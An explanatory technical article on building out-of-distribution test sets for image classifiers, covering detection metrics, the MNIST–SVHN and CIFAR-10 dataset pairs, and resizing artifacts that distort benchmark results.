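# Out-of-distribution test sets for image classifiers, built from dataset pairs and controlled perturbations

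## What an out-of-distribution test set is and what it measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "7". Developers usually build one by adjusting a neural network on a large collection of labelled pictures, the training set. They then test it on a second collection, the test set, which was not used in training, and count how often its labels are right. An out-of-distribution test set contains pictures that differ from the training pictures, either because they come from somewhere else or because somebody has altered them. Researchers use such sets to find out how a classifier behaves when its pictures change, which they can learn little about from an ordinary test set.

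### Training and testing from one source

The ordinary test assumes that the training and test pictures come from the same source and were collected in the same way. In statistical terms, both sets are drawn independently from one distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of picture and label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, calls this the closed-world assumption. Pictures that satisfy it are in-distribution (ID). Pictures with a source or an alteration that the training set does not represent are out-of-distribution (OOD).

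Dataset builders have to make the training and test distributions match. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain how they did this for handwritten digits. The American standards institute NIST had offered digits written by Census Bureau employees for training and digits written by high-school students for testing. The employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to recognise, so a bad test score could reflect the students' handwriting as much as any fault in the learning method. LeCun and colleagues therefore mixed the two groups, half and half, in both the training set and the test set, and made sure that no writer appeared in both sets. NIST's original division would now be called an out-of-distribution test, and they deliberately removed its distribution shift when they built MNIST.

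Nobody does this mixing for a classifier in use. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, note that engineers often have very little control over the pictures that arrive after deployment. Classifiers tend to fail when the pictures change, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, stress that they often fail silently, giving a wrong label with high confidence. Their example is a medical diagnosis model that confidently classifies a difficult case it should have flagged for a doctor. They describe estimating when a model is in error as "of great concern to AI Safety". Yang and colleagues give another example in their survey, a self-driving car that should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets an object that was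 not in its training data.

Four collections supply most of the raw material for tests of this kind:

- MNIST holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey, at 28 × 28 pixels.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) also shows the digits 0 to 9, but cut from Google Street View photographs of house numbers, in colour at 32 × 32 pixels; JuliaHub's *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset* lists 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing.
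- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes, consists of 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, in colour at 32 × 32 pixels.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and classifiers commonly receive them as crops of 224 × 224 pixels.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

A distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of images and labels, P(x, y), differs between training and testing. Researchers classify these shifts by how they affect the labels.

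Under covariate shift, the look of the images changes while the classes and the correct labels stay the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). For example, a classifier trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST might be tested on a photograph of a brass 7 on a front door. The photograph looks nothing like a pen stroke on white paper, but the correct label is still "7". Formally, P(x), the distribution of images, changes, while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, does not.

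A handwritten K shown to the same classifier is an example of semantic shift, in which the training and test sets have no class labels in common. The K may be written with the same pen and paper as the training digits, but the classifier has no label for it, so it will still return a digit.

In practice the two are hard to separate. Images of a new class nearly always look different from the training images, so a change in the labels also changes P(x). Researchers therefore distinguish near-OOD sets, whose new classes look much like the old ones, from far-OOD sets, whose new classes look very different. Whether a class counts as new also depends on what the classifier has learned. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) imagine a classifier with only two classes, "dog" and "vehicle". Strictly speaking, a cat is a new class for this classifier. But the network may in effect have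 learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is just an unusual animal.

### Accuracy and detection

Under covariate shift, every image belongs to one of the classifier's classes, so researchers can measure accuracy as the share of images the classifier labels correctly. They compare this with its accuracy on the ordinary test set. Classifiers that do better on the ordinary set often do better on the shifted one too, so some researchers measure effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary test accuracy would predict.

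Accuracy is useless under semantic shift because every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Researchers can instead measure OOD detection by computing a score for each picture and checking whether the scores separate OOD pictures from ID pictures. A working system would set a threshold on the score, accept pictures at or above it, and reject the others or pass them to a person.

Hendrycks and Gimpel computed their score from the classifier's own output. A network produces one raw number zᵢ per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The score is the largest of these, called the maximum softmax probability, and it tends to be lower for OOD pictures. It is a poor estimate of the chance that the classifier is right, because the exponential function magnifies small differences. For example, a raw output of 5 for one digit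 and 0 for the other nine already yields a "probability" of 94%. The score can still be used for detection, which only requires OOD pictures to score lower than ID pictures.

Researchers disagree about what a detector should reject. Most detection work aims to reject images of new classes. On that view the brass 7 should get a label, and *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) counts rejecting it as a mistake. The 2021 survey allows exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a cautious model should perhaps decline anything unlike its training data. The brass 7 would be rejected by that standard. A more recent approach, called failure detection, ignores where an image came from and counts it as ID if the model classifies it correctly and as OOD if it does not, so the brass 7 could be either, depending on the model. Readers therefore need to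 know which convention a paper uses to interpret its detection results.

### AUROC and FPR@95, worked by hand

Two figures dominate the reporting of detection results. Suppose a classifier gives ten ID pictures these maximum softmax probabilities, in per cent (the numbers are invented):

99, 98, 97, 96, 94, 91, 88, 83, 75, 58

and ten OOD pictures these:

95, 86, 78, 70, 64, 58, 52, 47, 41, 35

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD picture gets a more suspicious score (here, a lower one) than a randomly chosen ID picture. Ten pictures of each kind make 100 pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the ID picture scores higher, with ties counted as half. *In or Out?* (2023) states this convention for ties.

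| Score of the OOD picture | ID pictures that score higher |
|---|---|
| 95 | 4 |
| 86 | 7 |
| 78 | 8 |
| 70 | 9 |
| 64 | 9 |
| 58 | 9.5 (one tie) |
| 52, 47, 41 and 35 | 10 each |

The total is 86.5 out of 100, so the AUROC is 86.5%. A detector that scores at random gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of ID pictures accepted against the share of OOD pictures accepted as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and the area under it equals the probability from the pair count. Some authors treat the ID pictures as the "positive" group, and others the OOD pictures. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that this choice doesn't change the AUROC, because P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), where S is the score of an ID picture and E is the score of an OOD picture.

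FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID images. Lower is better, and a random detector scores 95%. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses the definition from Liang and colleagues' 2017 paper.

Since 95% of ten is not a whole number, the threshold in the example has to accept all ten ID pictures, which puts it at 58. Six OOD pictures score 58 or more (95, 86, 78, 70, 64 and 58), so the FPR@95 is 60%. With the 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, the detector can accept exactly 95% by rejecting the 500 with the lowest scores.

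If the one unusually low ID score in the example, 58, were a second 75 instead, the AUROC would rise only from 86.5% to 89%, but the FPR@95 would drop from 60% to 30%, because the threshold would move up to 75 and only three OOD pictures would clear it. A few odd ID pictures can therefore determine the FPR@95. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no engineer would choose.

Neither figure depends on how common foreign pictures are, but their frequency matters a great deal for a system in use. If one picture in a thousand is foreign, a detector that rejects 5% of ID pictures raises about fifty false alarms for every foreign picture it could catch. Hendrycks and Gimpel consider the AUROC less than ideal when the two groups differ greatly in frequency, and also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes the frequencies into account.

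### A second dataset or an altered copy

Collecting and labelling new pictures is expensive, so researchers mostly reuse existing ones. They take pictures from other datasets or distort the inputs, and Hendrycks and Gimpel already did both.

A cross-dataset pair uses one existing dataset for training and another for the OOD test. Building one mostly involves making the OOD images fit the classifier's input. Hendrycks and Gimpel converted CIFAR-10 images to black and white and rescaled them for an MNIST classifier, while Liang and colleagues cropped or shrank larger photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. The labels determine what the pair can measure. MNIST and SVHN have the same ten classes, so they form a shared-label pair, on which accuracy is meaningful. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no classes in common, so they form a disjoint-label pair, on which researchers can measure only OOD detection. They must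 also make sure that the OOD set contains no images from the training classes.

The other way to build an out-of-distribution test set is to apply a perturbation to the ordinary test set. A perturbation is a fixed procedure that alters each image, such as rotating it or adding noise, and its strength is the setting used, such as the angle or the noise level. Each altered image can be compared with its original, so any change in the classifier's answer must come from the perturbation. The original label can be reused if the perturbation is label-preserving, meaning that a person would still give the altered image that label. Turning a 6 upside down is not label-preserving, because the result looks like a 9. Some benchmarks call perturbations "corruptions" and combine a classifier's error rates on many of them into one score, such as ImageNet-C's mean corruption error (mCE).

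### Realism, controllability and informativeness

How useful a set is depends on three properties, and a gain in one often costs something in another.

Realism is how closely the pictures resemble those that a classifier would meet in use. A selfie that a user uploads to a food classifier is realistic, but a square of randomly coloured dots, which researchers have often used as a test image, is not. Resolution and the number of classes also matter. *ImageNet-OOD* objects that MNIST, SVHN and the CIFAR sets have too low a resolution and too few classes for their results to carry over to real conditions. There is no agreed standard for less clear cases. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, notes that the field lacks a consensus on what a "natural" perturbation is. The answer probably depends on the use: rotating an image by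 90 degrees is implausible for a camera on a car but normal for a microscope.

Controllability is how well the builder can change one property of the pictures by a known amount and leave the rest alone. Rotation by a chosen angle is highly controllable, while swapping MNIST for SVHN is not, because colour, background and digit shape all change together and the size of the change can't be adjusted. Djolonga and colleagues achieved a high degree of control with a synthetic set called SI-Score. They cut 614 objects from existing photographs, pasted them onto 867 natural backgrounds and varied the size in steps of 1% of the image area, the position over a grid of 441 points and the rotation in steps of 20 degrees. Researchers can use the resulting 611,608 images to trace the effect of each factor, but the objects sit in scenes where nobody would photograph them.

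Informativeness is how much one can learn about a classifier from its score on the test set. If every classifier scores close to 100%, or close to chance, the set does not help anyone choose between them. It also adds little if it ranks them in the same order as ordinary test accuracy. Djolonga and colleagues measured informativeness using 39 models from 12 groups. They trained a simple statistical classifier to predict a model's group from its ImageNet accuracy, first alone and then with one or two other scores. They took the improvement in the predictions as the information added by the extra scores.

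Their method shows only whether a number separates models, and one also needs to know what the number measures. If the OOD pictures in a detection test happen to be blurrier than the ID pictures, a high AUROC may reflect the blur, and the detector might miss a sharp picture of an unknown object. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang et al.) likewise warns that even hand-picked OOD pictures can carry hidden covariate shifts for a detector to exploit.

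## MNIST against SVHN: the same digits from two sources

MNIST and SVHN have the same ten classes, so anyone with a classifier for handwritten digits can test it on house numbers without labelling new pictures. Researchers in domain adaptation have used the pair for this reason. They try to adapt a classifier from one kind of picture, the source, to another, the target, usually with labels for the source only. The results that made the pair well known date from 2014 to 2021 and come from networks that are small by today's standards, so they are not a guide to how a current model would score.

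### Making the two sets fit

A builder has four things to do before an MNIST classifier can take the SVHN test.

1. Match the image size. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, resized every digit set they used to SVHN's 32 × 32 pixels. Adding a black border two pixels wide around the 28 × 28 MNIST images would also work, and it would keep the pen strokes at their original thickness.
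2. Match the channels. MNIST has one grey value per pixel and SVHN has three colour values, so the builder copies the grey value into red, green and blue. Turning SVHN grey instead would remove colour from the test.
3. Align the label codes. SVHN's original files use the code 10 for the digit 0. If the builder forgets to change it, every correctly recognised zero counts as an error.
4. Choose the test split. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) keeps to the standard training and test sets for this pair. Practice varies for other digit sets: the same paper describes two protocols for MNIST and USPS, one with about 2,000 training images from each set and one with all of them.

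After these steps the files are compatible, but the pictures still differ in at least five ways:

- Colour: MNIST digits are white on black, while a house number can be any colour on any other, including dark on light.
- Background: MNIST's is blank. SVHN's contains walls, doors, shadows and the edges of number plates.
- Shape: a pen made the MNIST digits, and most house numbers follow a printed or cast typeface. French, Mackiewicz and Fisher (2017), in *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation*, add that MNIST digits are uniform in size, aspect ratio and intensity range, while SVHN digits vary in size.
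- Neighbouring digits: a crop around the 4 in "142" often includes parts of the 1 and the 2. The label covers only the digit in the middle, and nothing in MNIST teaches a classifier to ignore the others.
- Class frequencies: MNIST has roughly equal numbers of each digit. In SVHN the digit 1 is the most common and makes up about a fifth of the test set, so a program that always answered "1" would score nearly 20%.

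### What an MNIST classifier scores elsewhere

Volpi and Murino trained a small convolutional network on MNIST alone and tested it on four other digit sets: SVHN, USPS, MNIST-M and SYN. USPS, like MNIST, contains greyscale handwritten digits. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended into colour photographs. SYN consists of computer-generated numbers in Windows fonts, designed to resemble SVHN. The network recognised 99.3% of MNIST's test digits, but its accuracies on the other sets, averaged over six training runs, were much lower.

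| Test set | Ordinary training | With random transformations | With searched transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 81.2 | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| MNIST-M | 59.0 | 75.1 | 81.6 |
| SYN | 47.7 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| SVHN | 36.5 | 39.5 | 48.9 |

The last two columns show what happened when they altered the training images. They collected ten kinds of operation, such as changing the contrast or strengthening the red channel, with 211 settings in all. Chains of three operations give 211³, or about 9.4 million, possible alterations. For the middle column, they applied randomly chosen chains during training.

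For the last column, Volpi and Murino searched for the chains that lowered accuracy the most. A genetic algorithm started with ten random chains and measured the network's accuracy under each. It favoured the chains with the lowest accuracy, recombined them, changed some operations at random and repeated. Against an ordinary network, this search found chains that cut accuracy on MNIST's own test digits to about 12%. During training, they ran a search after every 10,000 updates, 100 times in all, and each time added the worst chain to the alterations in use. The finished networks scored about 98% even under the worst chains a new search found.

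This training raised accuracy on SVHN by 12 points without using any SVHN images, though the classifier still misclassified half of the digits. The result varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the genetic algorithm's small lead over a random search for bad chains (47.4%) is weak evidence that it works better. The gain was largest on MNIST-M, which differs from MNIST only in colour and background, and smallest on USPS, where the digits differ mainly in shape. This is to be expected, since the operations mostly change colour.

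### Why SVHN to MNIST is easier than the reverse

Papers on domain adaptation usually report a "source-only" baseline, the accuracy of a classifier that has seen no target images, which shows how a plain classifier handles the shift. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) includes experiments in both directions, from MNIST to SVHN and from SVHN to MNIST. So do its longer version, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin and colleagues, 2015), and *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Shu and colleagues, 2018).

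| Source-only accuracy (%) | SVHN to MNIST | MNIST to SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ganin and Lempitsky | 59.2 | no figure given |
| Ganin and colleagues | 54.9 | about 25 |
| Shu and colleagues | 77.0 | 27.9 |
| Shu and colleagues, normalised images | 82.4 | 40.9 |

A classifier trained on SVHN's house numbers does far better on MNIST's handwritten digits than one trained on MNIST does on SVHN. Ganin and Lempitsky expected this because SVHN is more diverse. A network that has learned to recognise a 7 in many colours, sizes and typefaces can't rely on any one of them, and a white 7 on black is just another variant. MNIST has no dark strokes or textured backgrounds, so training on it doesn't teach a network to handle them. Ganin and Lempitsky also examined the features, which are the numbers a network computes internally before it outputs a label. The features of the two datasets were clearly separate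 in the MNIST-trained network and much more mixed in the SVHN-trained one.

MNIST is also an easier test, as *Co-regularized Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) and *Contrastively Smoothed Class Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) both point out, so some of the asymmetry would remain even if the two shifts were equally severe. When Ganin and colleagues trained networks on the target set itself, they reached 99.4% on MNIST and 92.2% on SVHN, a difference of 7 points. The source-only accuracies differ by about 30 points. The diversity of the training images therefore probably explains more of the asymmetry than the ease of the test, although accuracy after training on the target set is only a crude measure of how hard that set is for a classifier trained on another dataset.

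Adaptation methods have since closed most of the gap. In 2014 Ganin and Lempitsky reported that their method failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN, and they knew of no other method that could do it without SVHN labels. Shu and colleagues reached 76.5% in 2018, *Co-regularized Alignment* reached 88% later that year, and *Virtual Mixup Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) reports a best result of 96.4%. However, these methods train on unlabelled SVHN images, so SVHN is no longer out of distribution for the finished classifier. Shu and colleagues also used 1,000 labelled SVHN images to tune their settings. The 96.4% figure therefore shows what is possible after collecting images from the new source, but it doesn't measure how well a classifier performs without them.

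### One figure and several causes

Volpi and Murino's ordinary network lost 63 points between MNIST and SVHN. That total does not show how much each of the five changes contributed.

A natural remedy is to undo one change and measure how much accuracy returns. Shu and colleagues in effect did this with instance normalisation, which rescales each colour channel of an image so that its overall brightness and contrast no longer matter. This raised accuracy from MNIST to SVHN by 13 points, from 27.9% to 40.9%, as the last two rows of the table above show. These 13 points can't be added to the 12 from the searched transformations, because both methods deal with brightness and contrast and probably correct the classification of many of the same images.

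Even if each fix removes only one problem, the gains from separate fixes may not sum to the gain from applying them together. Suppose an image has both a cluttered background and a neighbouring digit, and either is enough to make the classifier fail. Removing only one of them would not correct the error, so a researcher who tested the fixes one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither problem mattered.

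A single change to the MNIST test digits can lower accuracy nearly as much as switching to SVHN. When Volpi and Murino inverted the digits to black on white, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 43.6%, though the change would hardly trouble a person. Inverted colours do not seem to explain most of the SVHN loss, however, because the networks trained with searched transformations recognised 99.2% of the inverted digits and still misclassified half of the SVHN images.

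Source-only accuracy also depends on the network and training procedure. From MNIST to SVHN, it is 36.5% in Volpi and Murino, 27.9% in Shu and colleagues, and 23.1% for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, in Deng, Gould and Zheng's *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (2021). Shu and colleagues also list how much earlier methods improved on source-only training, and these margins imply a baseline of about 53% for French and colleagues, who randomly altered their training images. A ten-point difference between two papers may therefore be unrelated to the methods they propose.

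French and colleagues also trained a network on labelled MNIST and unlabelled SVHN images together, and its error on SVHN first fell and then rose steeply. They recorded its answers after each pass through the data and found that it gradually came to label most SVHN images "1". The network had learned to tell the two datasets apart and was giving SVHN images the most common label. They fixed this by penalising lopsided predictions. A network with this failure would score about 20%, close to LeNet-5's 23.1%, and only their individual answers would show whether the two networks fail in the same way.

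### Sets between the two

Builders have tried to fill the space between MNIST and SVHN with sets that change fewer things at once. Ganin and Lempitsky made MNIST-M by laying each MNIST digit over a patch cut at random from a colour photograph and taking the absolute difference of the two images, pixel by pixel and channel by channel:

I_out = |I_digit − I_photo|

Pixel values range from 0 to 255. The black background of an MNIST digit is 0, so the photograph shows through unchanged. A white stroke is 255, so the photograph appears inverted there. For example, a photo pixel of 200 stays at 200 outside the stroke and becomes 55 inside it. Where the photograph is mid-grey, at about 128, inversion barely changes it and the stroke nearly disappears, but people can still easily read the digits as a whole.

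Each MNIST-M image keeps the shape, position and label of its original, so any loss of accuracy must come from the new colours and textures. The loss is large. Source-only accuracy was 57.5% in Ganin and Lempitsky, 52.3% in the longer version of that paper, 58.5% in Shu and colleagues, and 59.0% in Volpi and Murino. These figures agree far more closely than those for SVHN.

However, MNIST-M differs from SVHN in more than difficulty. Instance normalisation gained 13 points on SVHN but only 1.4 on MNIST-M. The texture inside and around the strokes seems to cause the errors on MNIST-M, and rescaling the brightness of the whole image can't remove it. A classifier that does better on MNIST-M may have learned to handle a kind of background that SVHN's house numbers don't have.

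Ganin and colleagues made SYN to imitate SVHN. They generated about 500,000 images of one-, two- and three-digit numbers, choosing by hand how much to vary position, orientation, colours and blur. They thought the biggest remaining difference was the structured clutter behind real house numbers. A network trained on SYN alone scored 86.7% on SVHN, against 92.2% for one trained on SVHN itself. The missing clutter therefore seems to lower accuracy by a few points at most once a classifier has seen printed digits in colour with others beside them. SYN also has about eight times as many images as MNIST, so comparing results from the two training sets is not quite fair.

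Deng and colleagues built intermediate sets for a different purpose. They wanted to estimate a classifier's accuracy on pictures from a new source, which seldom come with the labels needed to measure it. They began by making 1,000 versions of the MNIST test set with backgrounds from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The digits kept their labels, so they could measure the true accuracy on every version.

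The estimate relies on a second task that needs no human labels. They trained LeNet-5 to name the digit and also to recognise whether an image had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Anyone can turn an unlabelled image and check the answer. Across the synthetic sets, accuracy on the two tasks rose and fell together, and a straight line described the relation well:

digit accuracy = w₁ × rotation accuracy + w₀

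They fitted the line's coefficients, w₁ and w₀, on the synthetic sets. For a new set, they measured only the rotation accuracy and used the line to estimate the digit accuracy.

| Test set | True accuracy (%) | Estimate from rotation (%) | Share of images with confidence above 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 23.1 | 24.8 | 22.1 |
| USPS | 65.5 | 53.1 | 30.4 |

The last column gives a simpler estimate, which counts an image as correctly classified if the network's largest softmax probability exceeds 0.9. It does as well as the rotation method on SVHN, but on USPS it is off by 35 points, compared with 12 for the rotation method. The error may be larger on USPS, the set closer to MNIST, because the synthetic sets vary the background, while USPS differs from MNIST in the shape of its digits. Two real test sets are too few to be sure. Digits are also poorly suited to the rotation method, since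 an upside-down 0 or 8 looks much like an upright one.

### The shift inside MNIST

Comparisons like MNIST against SVHN treat MNIST's own test set as unshifted from its training set. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) checked this in *Failing Loudly*, while testing methods that detect a change between two collections of images, and found that MNIST's original training and test sets differ measurably.

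To find out how, they trained a second classifier to predict which of the two sets an image came from, and looked at the images it classified with the most confidence, many of which were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. Comparing the two groups gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups came from one distribution. This is below their threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, which already allows for testing each of the 784 pixels separately.

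LeCun and colleagues' rule that no writer may appear in both sets may partly explain the difference. Each writer contributed many digits, so a few people with an unusual 6 can shift the average of one set. The statistical test also assumes that the sixes are independent, but sixes by the same writer are not fully independent, so the p-value is probably too small. Reshuffling all the images would remove the difference but would put the same people's handwriting in both sets.

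Rabanser and colleagues judged the shift harmless. They took the images that looked most typical of the test set, obtained their true labels, and found that the digit classifier did no worse on them. With enough images, a statistical test can find a difference between almost any two collections, and that difference may not affect the classifier's accuracy.

### Should a detector flag a house number?

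SVHN poses the same problem as the brass 7 on a larger scale. A detector of new classes should accept every house number, while a failure detector should accept only those the classifier labels correctly. It should therefore reject the roughly 63% of SVHN images that Volpi and Murino's ordinary network misclassifies. In the opposite direction, the better of Shu and colleagues' two SVHN classifiers labels 82% of MNIST digits correctly, so rejecting every MNIST digit would discard those correct answers.

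An AUROC for this pair would also be a poor measure of the detector. Copying MNIST's grey values into three channels makes the channels identical, which they almost never are in a colour photograph. A rule that compares red with green would separate the two sets almost perfectly without using any information about digits.

*Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2018) uses only the SVHN digits 0 to 4 as the training set and all ten MNIST digits as the target set, so the system has to label a handwritten 3 but reject a handwritten 7. The colour rule can't separate these two digits because both are grey. Methods that align the network's representations of the two sets do badly because they also match the 7 to one of the known digits. The paper's method separated the unknown digits better, but it worked less well from SVHN to MNIST than between USPS and MNIST, where the images are more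 alike. When the training set is CIFAR-10 instead, a detector should reject every SVHN image.

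## CIFAR-10 against SVHN, LSUN and TinyImageNet: pairs with no class in common

CIFAR-10 has no class for house numbers, bedrooms or churches, so researchers use pictures of these only to test detection. Many detectors separate them from CIFAR-10's test images almost perfectly, but some very simple programs do too, because the datasets differ in sharpness, contrast and file preparation as well as content.

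### Making a standard pair

Hendrycks and Gimpel established the practice of treating whole datasets as out-of-distribution in 2016. Liang and colleagues extended it a year later, when they introduced the detection method ODIN. For CIFAR-10, they took out-of-distribution images from LSUN, which contains photographs of ten kinds of scene; TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet; and iSUN, another collection of scenes. SVHN also became a common choice.

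1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Crop or shrink the foreign images to 32 × 32 pixels, unless they already have that size, as SVHN's do.
3. Rescale the pixel values of both sets with the constants used in training.
4. Compute a score for every foreign image and every CIFAR-10 test image, and report the AUROC or the FPR@95.

Images from LSUN and TinyImageNet must be cropped or shrunk to match CIFAR-10's 32×32 pixels. A crop that small from a photograph of a bedroom may show only wall. Shrinking keeps the whole room, but the result depends on the software used. Liang and colleagues released cropped and resized versions of both datasets, with 10,000 images in each version, and many later papers reused the files. TinyImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, so strictly speaking it shares classes with CIFAR-10.

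### What careless shrinking leaves behind

When a photograph 256 pixels wide is shrunk to 32 pixels wide, each pixel of the small image corresponds to a block of 8 × 8 pixels in the large one. Better resizing methods take some kind of average of the 64 values in the block. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, the crudest method, copies one value and discards the other 63.

Averaging and copying give the same result on a clear sky. Along a slanting roof edge, averaging produces intermediate shades, while copying produces a staircase. The methods differ most on fine texture, such as a speckled wall whose pixels are either 80 or 160 at random. Averages of 64 such pixels all lie close to 120, and the squared difference between two neighbouring averages is about 50. Copied pixels are still 80 or 160, so the squared difference between neighbours averages 3,200. Copying therefore makes the small image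 look as if noise had been added, an effect called aliasing.

CIFAR-10's images don't have this roughness, so a detector can reject a badly shrunken image of a bedroom because it is rough, without identifying the bedroom or even ruling out a horse.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found such noise in the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet files and blamed an incorrect resizing procedure. To show how much it mattered, they built a detector that contains no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

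TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

and takes the distance between this total and its average over the training images. An image is suspicious if it is much rougher or much smoother than CIFAR-10 usually is. This smoothness score reached an AUROC of 95.7% on LSUN and 90.5% on TinyImageNet. The maximum softmax probability of an ordinary trained classifier reached 90.7% and 88.3%.

They then made replacement sets with a correct resizing operation. For LSUN, they drew 1,000 new photographs from each of the ten scene types. For ImageNet, they drew 10,000 images from a 30-class subset, leaving out four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as "airliner" and "ambulance".

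| AUROC (%) | LSUN, old | LSUN, repaired | ImageNet, old | ImageNet, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7 | 44.1 | 90.5 | 52.8 |
| Rotation prediction | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| CSI | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |

The smoothness score fell to about chance, as it should. The rotation detector scores an image by how well a network predicts which way up it is. CSI, proposed by Tack and colleagues, trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to rotated copies. Both methods learn from unlabelled images, and both lost between 4 and 12 points. The softmax score, the only one in the table that uses class labels, lost at most about 3 points, so it seems to have depended less on the roughness. The repaired sets differ in their photographs as well as their resizing,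 so the losses can't be attributed to the resizing alone.

The repair also doesn't help with SVHN, whose images never needed shrinking. The smoothness score reaches 85.9% there, close to the softmax score's 88.6%, because house-number images naturally differ from CIFAR-10 images in smoothness.

### The same photographs shrunk in four ways

Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, ran a controlled version of this comparison. They shrank the same 10,000 LSUN test images with each of four interpolation methods from Pillow, a widely used image library. Nearest-neighbour copies single pixels, while the bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods compute different weighted averages. The table gives the FPR@95 (lower is better) of four detectors on a network trained on CIFAR-10.

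| FPR@95 (%) | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| Gram matrices | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| Anchoring | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The energy score combines all the classifier's raw outputs, as log Σ exp(zᵢ), instead of taking only the largest probability. The Gram-matrix detector records how strongly pairs of features occur together in the network's layers and flags images whose values fall outside the range seen in training. These correlations describe texture well, which probably explains why the detector is so sensitive to aliasing. With the same photographs and network, it wrongly accepted 1.8% of the LSUN images after nearest-neighbour shrinking and 46.2% after bilinear shrinking, falling from the best of the four detectors to roughly the level of the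 softmax baseline.

Anchoring is Anirudh and Thiagarajan's own method. Their network receives a randomly chosen training image, the anchor, together with the difference between the anchor and the test image. They repeat this with several anchors and lower the confidence when the predictions disagree. The change of interpolation affected anchoring less than the Gram matrices, but still nearly doubled its error rate. With CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) as the training set, bilinear shrinking raised anchoring's error rate from 51.1% to 75.4% and the energy score's from 52.4% to 84.9%.

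Anyone building a test set needs to record the library and its settings along with the interpolation method, because bilinear filters differ between libraries. Pillow's filter widens as the image shrinks, so it takes in the whole block of pixels. Bilinear routines in some other libraries read only the four nearest pixels however much the image shrinks, which also produces aliasing.

### A mixture of three Gaussians

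*Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) uses an even cruder detector than the smoothness score. It fits a mixture of three Gaussians (a weighted sum of three bell curves) to the pixel values of CIFAR-10's colour channels, and counts an image as foreign if its pixel values are improbable under this mixture. The model ignores how neighbouring pixels relate, so it cannot represent edges or objects.

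They report average precision. If a detector flags images in order of suspicion, precision is the share of flagged images that are really foreign, and recall is the share of foreign images flagged so far. Average precision weights the precision at each step by the gain in recall:

AP = Σₖ precisionₖ × (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁)

A random detector's average precision equals the share of out-of-distribution images in the test, so it is about 50% when the two sets are the same size.

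| Foreign images | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 99.77 |
| iSUN | 99.21 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.03 |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.84 |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06 |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class (mean of ten) | 11.17 |

The near-perfect results on resized images may come from the same fault as before. Resizing by copying single pixels preserves very dark and very bright values that averaging would have pulled towards the middle, so pixel values are more spread out than in CIFAR-10. Cropping involves no interpolation, so the high figure for cropped TinyImageNet needs another explanation. The most obvious one is a difference in how people collected the photographs.

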